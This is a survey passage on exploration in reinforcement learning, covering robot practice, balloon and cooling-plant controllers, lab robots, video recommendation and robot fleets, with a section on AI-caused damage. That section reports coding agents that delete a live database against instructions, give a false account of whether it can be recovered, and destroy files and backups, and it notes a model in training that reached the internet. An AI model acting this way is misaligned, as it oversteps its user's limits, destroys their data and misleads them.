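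TwinRL shows that a robot can fail to learn an ordinary movement in an unfamiliar place. It provides less evidence about unusual movements, because the twin generates demonstrations by adapting one successful movement to new positions. This changes where the robot acts much more than how, so the robot can learn to insert a block anywhere on the table but still learn only one way to do it.

The result also depends on how the robot explored. TwinRL's training objective rewards success and imitation, but not uncertainty or novelty, and the team moved the robot straight into region B. A robot that started at the edge of region A might have gradually reached region B, much as Kowshik and colleagues' robots did when the range of their starting positions was slowly widened, but the TwinRL team didn't test this.

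Failed attempts in the twin were a poor substitute for failures on the real robot. When the team started real practice with data from 20 successful simulated attempts, the robot reached 100% success in 3,500 steps. When they added 40 simulated failures, it reached only 70% after 7,000 steps. They think the simulated failures were too random to resemble the real robot's mistakes.

The TwinRL team compares its findings to a dispute about language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many tries at each mathematics or programming problem. Reinforcement learning made success on the first try more likely, but the original models solved more problems given enough tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead of its trained version after 128 tries. Yue and colleagues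 concluded that the training favoured solutions the model could already find, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers could add new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), however, the trained model could solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, though it increasingly lost the ability to solve others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities. The question was still open in November 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes a model's outputs rather than its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, find that training on hard problems lets a model solve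 more of them, but that too much of it makes the model forget how to solve easier ones, which can hide the gain.

### Exploring among known behaviours

A robot can also use demonstrations to decide what to try next. If someone asks for "a cup" and there are two on the table, a robot that imitates people may keep picking up the one that appears more often in its data. If its demonstrators chose the other cup 5% of the time, the robot needs 20 attempts on average to try it. *Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) trains a robot to choose actions that an expert might take but that the robot hasn't tried yet.

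They measure how well a set of experiences covers the possible states. With a finite number of states, the measure is

coverage = 1 / Σ 1/(N(s) + λ)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and λ is a small constant. Suppose the robot has reached for the left cup four times and the right one never, and λ is 1. Another reach to the left would give a coverage of 1/(1/6 + 1), or 0.86. A reach to the right would give 1/(1/5 + 1/2), or 1.43.

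During training, the policy receives a demonstrator's situation, a set of earlier experiences and the coverage of that set once the demonstrator's next movements are added. It learns to predict those movements. When the policy runs on the robot, the team gives it the robot's own recent attempts and a high coverage value. The policy then favours movements that experts make but that this robot hasn't tried, and it can switch from one cup to the other without further training.

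In a simulated benchmark where the robot didn't know which of several tasks to do, the method needed a third to a half as many attempts as ordinary imitation. On a real arm with two objects in front of it, the robot had five attempts to touch both. With the method, it succeeded about 40% more often than with an imitation policy or with OpenVLA, a much larger general-purpose model, and needed two fewer attempts on average. The real-world test was small, with 24 trials per method, and touching an object is an easy goal.

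Adding random noise to the imitating policy helped in simulation when the task was hidden from the robot, but made performance considerably worse when the robot knew the task, probably because the noise spoiled movements that would otherwise have worked. Behavioral Exploration avoids this by varying only which expert behaviour the robot picks, so it can't find a behaviour that no expert showed. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open how a robot could use its demonstrations to go beyond them.

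### A safety limit or a ceiling on discovery?

A strong prior makes practice less chaotic. In the Ethernet task, robots that didn't receive the model's proposal as an input eventually performed as well as the others, but they behaved oddly early on and failed considerably more often during practice. Fewer failures mean less wear on the hardware and fewer chances to break something.

But distance from human behaviour is a poor measure of danger. RL Token's penalty would be 4β for pushing a plug 2 millimetres sideways, which may bend its pins, and 10,000β for a 100-millimetre detour through empty air, which may be harmless. Staying close to the imitating policy is also only as safe as the policy itself. In TwinRL's region B, a penalty for leaving that policy would have kept the robot close to movements that never worked.

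HIL-SERL guards against damage more directly. Its controller limits how hard the arm can push, a box limits where the arm can go, and the operator can take over. The computer started after the robot had assembled its parts, so the training hadn't ruined them. The box and the force limit don't depend on what people usually do, so the robot can try unfamiliar movements within them.

The box also keeps the search small, which may explain why the two teams reached different conclusions about staying close to human behaviour. HIL-SERL's robots worked inside a box, and DAPG's pull towards the demonstrations gave worse results than no pull on two of the three tasks. The RL Token team used no box, and removing the pull did more damage than any other change they made. When they ran HIL-SERL on the Ethernet task at 50 decisions a second instead of the original 10, it failed, which they blame on the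 faster decisions and the missing box. The tasks and algorithms differ too much to be sure, but a robot seems to need something to narrow its search, and this doesn't always have to be human behaviour.

How much the prior limits a robot depends on what the robot has to discover. RL Token's wiggle shows that a robot can find a useful action nobody demonstrated if small changes lead to it. TwinRL's robot couldn't reliably do a familiar task a short distance away when nothing in its experience led there. Weakening the penalty wouldn't be enough in such cases, because the robot would still have to succeed at least once before it could learn from that success.

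Most research in this area tries to get more out of each attempt rather than change which attempts the robot makes. *ExToken* (2026) criticizes earlier work on vision-language-action models for this and tries to make the robot's attempts more varied. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a successor to HIL-SERL, instead shapes the robot's value estimates around the actions its operators chose. Iten and colleagues gave a vision-language-action model a touch bonus that rewards the robot for seeking out what it doesn't know, but so far only in simulation.

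## Deployed systems that explore and reports of damage

Some systems explore while they do real work, so a bad action can leave a building too warm or waste a customer's time. Others learn in a simulator and stop exploring before anyone relies on them. Both approaches can succeed, but only live exploration tests whether an agent can safely try new things in the world.

### Balloons that learned before they flew

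Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon could control only its height, so to stay near its customers it had to find heights where the wind blew the right way. It could measure the wind only along its own path, and forecasts for everywhere else were unreliable.

In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Candido (2020), then Loon's chief technology officer, describes how the company replaced a controller that engineers had refined for years. The new one learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In flight, the trained network chose a movement every few minutes at most, and a safety layer could overrule it. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, the scientific paper on the project, credits part of the success to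 data augmentation, training on altered copies of the data so that the controller can cope with errors.

In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with each controller over Peru, and the one with the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. A longer test over the Pacific took 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours. The balloons had to stay within 50 kilometres of a fixed point, and those with the learned controller did so more of the time while using less power.

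They also flew differently. The older controller flew quickly towards the target, often overshot it and had to turn back, tracing figures of eight. The learned controller mostly let the balloon drift inside the permitted area and saved power for when it was needed. The agent discovered this passive style, which nobody had designed, in the simulator, and the flights showed that it also worked in real wind. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) later turned the problem into a simulated benchmark for other researchers.

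### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that explored on real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane let it run the chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning, at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator, so the agent had to learn from the plants themselves.

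Every five minutes, the agent chose up to twelve settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, in four steps:

1. It listed about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 limited measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant.
3. It discarded any combination for which a predicted measurement, plus the networks' disagreement about it, broke a limit.
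4. Usually it picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus disagreement. In 5% of decisions it explored, choosing at random but favouring low predicted energy use *minus* disagreement.

Suppose the water must stay below 45°F. If the networks predict 44.5°F and disagree by 0.3°F, the combination passes at 44.8°F. If they disagree by 0.8°F, it fails at 45.3°F, even when the agent is exploring. Now suppose one passing combination is predicted to use 500 kilowatts, give or take 5, and another 505, give or take 20. The agent normally adds the uncertainty, compares 505 with 525, and picks the first. When it explores, it subtracts the uncertainty, compares 495 with 485, and favors the second. So when exploring, it is optimistic about saving energy but pessimistic about staying within limits, much like SOOPER, which added a margin for uncertainty to its predicted costs.

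That is about 14 exploratory decisions out of 288 a day. If the agent found no permitted combination, or broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, the plant's conventional controller took over automatically. Staff could also switch the agent off, and an operator had to flip a switch before the agent could take control again.

The agent and the conventional controller ran each site's plant on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for weather and demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9% on the campus and 13% in the commercial building. The agent kept measurements within their limits about as often as the conventional controller did, and both sometimes broke them. Savings grew during the trial, but learning may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also fixed software and the weather cooled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*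 (2026) still classes this work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

The trial also showed why the agent needed its own data. The conventional controller had followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its records. A network trained on those records learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from conditions such as the weather. The team eventually trained only on the agent's data, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. They couldn't measure how much this helped because each comparison would have required another long trial.

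Some of the agent's choices were unfamiliar. It often ran the cooling towers harder than the conventional controller did, which used more power there but saved more in the chillers. It also learned to work around badly calibrated sensors. When the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, the agent could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet a 45°F limit. This depended on the main sensor being accurate. If that sensor had drifted instead, the agent could have learned to keep the reading within its limit while the water was too warm.

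Building managers had never had to write down every rule they followed, and some of the first limits they wrote ruled out settings that the conventional controller already used. Other combinations of rules left the agent with no permitted action. Trane and the researchers then loosened the rules. They still used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the agent predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

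### A fixed menu for a laboratory

A laboratory robot can also explore freely within limits people set beforehand. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes a robot that searched for better mixtures for producing hydrogen from water with light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, using Bayesian optimisation to choose which mixtures to try next, and found some six times as active as those it started with.

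Chemists had chosen the ingredients and the range of amounts, which gave the robot ten quantities to vary. Within those limits it could try mixtures that no chemist had thought of, and a poor one wasted only a small sample. It couldn't add new ingredients, which prevented unknown reactions but also ruled out any discovery that needed a new chemical. Fixing the list of ingredients doesn't make every combination safe, so chemists have to judge the most dangerous one before the search begins.

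### Videos that nobody has watched

A poor video recommendation usually wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time, so a platform can explore on a much larger scale. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on a short-video service with billions of users. A system that shows only what it predicts people will like gets no feedback on anything else, so viewers may never see good new videos.

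The team reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these places and had to compete with the rest. The usual way to measure the effect of such a change is to give two groups of users different systems but the same videos. In this case, a video that became popular through exploration in one group would spread to the other. The team therefore divided the videos as well as the users so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos.

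With exploration, 119% more videos went on to earn over 100 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000, one million or ten million rose by about half. The reserved places therefore helped videos that later did well without them.

To test whether viewers benefited, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and fell further when the team hid more videos. The researchers infer that making more videos discoverable should make users happier. That seems plausible, but adding obscure videos may not affect users in the same way as hiding videos they already enjoy.

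A second test was more direct. It used a form of posterior sampling, in which the system ranks videos by a random draw around its prediction instead of by the prediction itself. The prediction was whether the user would finish the video, and the draw had variance

σ² · φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the user and the video, Σ summarizes the descriptions the system has already seen, and σ² sets the amount of noise. If φ were always 1, the variance would be about σ²/n after n examples, so the draws would vary less as data came in, as they do for a slot machine. In practice, the system was most uncertain about new and unpopular videos.

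The team tried this on 0.3% of traffic for six weeks. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the age of the video, and the number of topics each user responded to rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied users also rose, but a model estimated satisfaction from predicted survey answers, so this measure wouldn't reveal a harmful video that viewers enjoyed.

### Fleets that practise together

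A single robot makes so few attempts that it seldom encounters anything rare. Three projects published in 2026 address this by having many two-armed robots from the company AgiBot practise at once and share what they learn.

In *SOP* (2026), ten robots restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes for three hours. They sent their attempts to a central server and received updated policies, which they loaded only between attempts so that the policy never changed mid-movement. A person could take over when a robot was about to fail. The final policy succeeded 94 to 98% of the time when it learned by imitating these corrections, and did less well with RECAP. On the shelf tasks, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots needed 72.

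Practice helped far more than extra demonstrations. Three hours of practice raised one model from 57% to 80%, while 80 more hours of demonstrations raised the same model from 58% to only 61%. But models with less pretraining still scored lower after practice, and *SOP* concludes that practice mainly refines what a model has already learned.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots, using data from failures as well as successes. After four hours of online practice, the policy's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.88 after training on recorded data alone and 0.76 for a model that only imitated people. Some imperfect steps in the longer tasks, such as making tea, get half credit, so the score isn't quite a success rate.

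The method ties the policy to the original model with a KL penalty, as in the previous section, so the robots can't learn a behaviour that the original model never produces. The robots also got no bonus for uncertainty. People did part of the exploring by steering robots into likely failures while recording the earlier data.

AGIBOT's own account of its project, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), opens by describing a robot that makes tea and cocktails in someone's home. The experiments were much more controlled, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety. Safety in this kind of practice depends heavily on the operators who watch the robots.

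The largest fleet, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), had 96 robots. People demonstrated the tasks and corrected the robots at first, but later only reset the scene, watched for danger and marked each attempt as a success or failure. When a robot failed, the system searched for successful attempts that had passed through similar situations and trained more heavily on those. In tests on two robots not used in training, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time.

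A fleet of robots is more likely than a single robot to produce rare behaviour. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day. If a behaviour has a one in ten thousand chance of appearing in each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once that day is 63% for the fleet and about 1% for a single robot. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, the fleet's chance is only 1%. Since the robots learn only from successful attempts, a strange movement is useful only if it works the first time.

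Sharing data from too few robots could also make the policy worse. With eight robots, performance on phone packing fell below its starting level, perhaps because the robots' successes covered too few of the situations where others failed.

The 96-robot run is unusual in having a published list of faults. There were 30 faults on 22 robots. Of these faults, 19 began with computers or networks and 9 with hardware such as joints, batteries and sensors. They took up only 1.3% of the robots' time, because the other robots kept working while one restarted. However, that figure measures lost time rather than damage, and the fault categories don't separate ordinary wear from harm done by a bad action.

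### When software agents destroy data

The clearest public reports of irreversible damage come from coding agents, language models that run commands on a user's computer or cloud account. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, reported on X that Replit's agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told him it couldn't restore them, but he recovered them with Replit's rollback feature. The missing limit was a barrier between development data and the live product's data, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to add.

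In the same month, Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI to move a folder of coding experiments. He reported that the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Windows then treated the folder's name as a file name, so each file overwrote the one before it. The agent couldn't find the files afterwards. Listing the destination's contents before moving anything would have exposed the mistake.

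An agent can also delete data along with its backups. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to clean up duplicate cloud resources. He wrote that the agent proposed a command that deletes everything described in a configuration file, and that he let it go ahead because the explanation sounded logical. The file also described his live course platform, so the command deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, made separate backups and began approving and running such commands himself.

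None of these agents seems to have been exploring. They acted on false beliefs about which files, folders or databases a command would affect. In Gupta's case, more exploration would have helped, and the agent could have read the folder without changing anything. But outsiders usually see only the commands and the agent's explanation, which may be wrong, as Lemkin found when the rollback worked. They can rarely tell whether an agent was trying something uncertain or made a mistake.

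Reports of damage can show that a failure is possible and which safeguard would have stopped it, but not how common it is. Companies have reasons to keep accidents private, and people rarely write about an agent that ran without causing damage. The reported successes are hard to compare with these failures because most of the results come from the organisations that built or operated the systems.

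Developers of the largest models have also tightened their limits during training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a model in training reached the internet. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company later decided to keep frontier models offline while they train.

### How much each limit restricts

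These deployments and the fixes made after accidents use nearly the same few limits. Some of these limits keep an agent closer to familiar behaviour than others.

| Limit | Example | Unfamiliar behaviour it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded actions | Permitted ranges for cooling settings and chemical ingredients | Anything outside the range, but no unusual combination within it |
| Fallback to a conventional controller | The cooling plants | Actions that break a limit or seem likely to |
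| Human takeover or approval | Robot fleets and deletion commands | Whatever the person doesn't recognise as safe |
| Staged rollout | A test on 0.3% of the video service's traffic | None, though rare dangers may not show up |
| Separate backups | Grigorev's database after the accident | None, but they protect only what someone can copy |

Of the limits on exploration, human approval most directly tends to keep an agent close to what people already know, because an operator may stop a movement just for looking strange. Approval can also fail to prevent harm. Grigorev saw the agent's proposal and found it reasonable. Cohen and colleagues expected this problem with mentors who veto actions they don't fully understand. Approval also takes too much time for routine decisions, since someone who approved every change to a cooling plant would have to respond 288 times a day.

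Backups and staged rollouts let a system try many more new things because they limit the damage from a failure rather than what the system can do. With a tested backup, a software agent can make a change that nobody has made before and undo it if it fails. Undoing a change works less well once it has reached other people. For physical systems, the closest equivalent is a spare part or a second machine. The cooling agent could fall back on the old controller, which could take over the plant within minutes but couldn't have repaired a damaged chiller.
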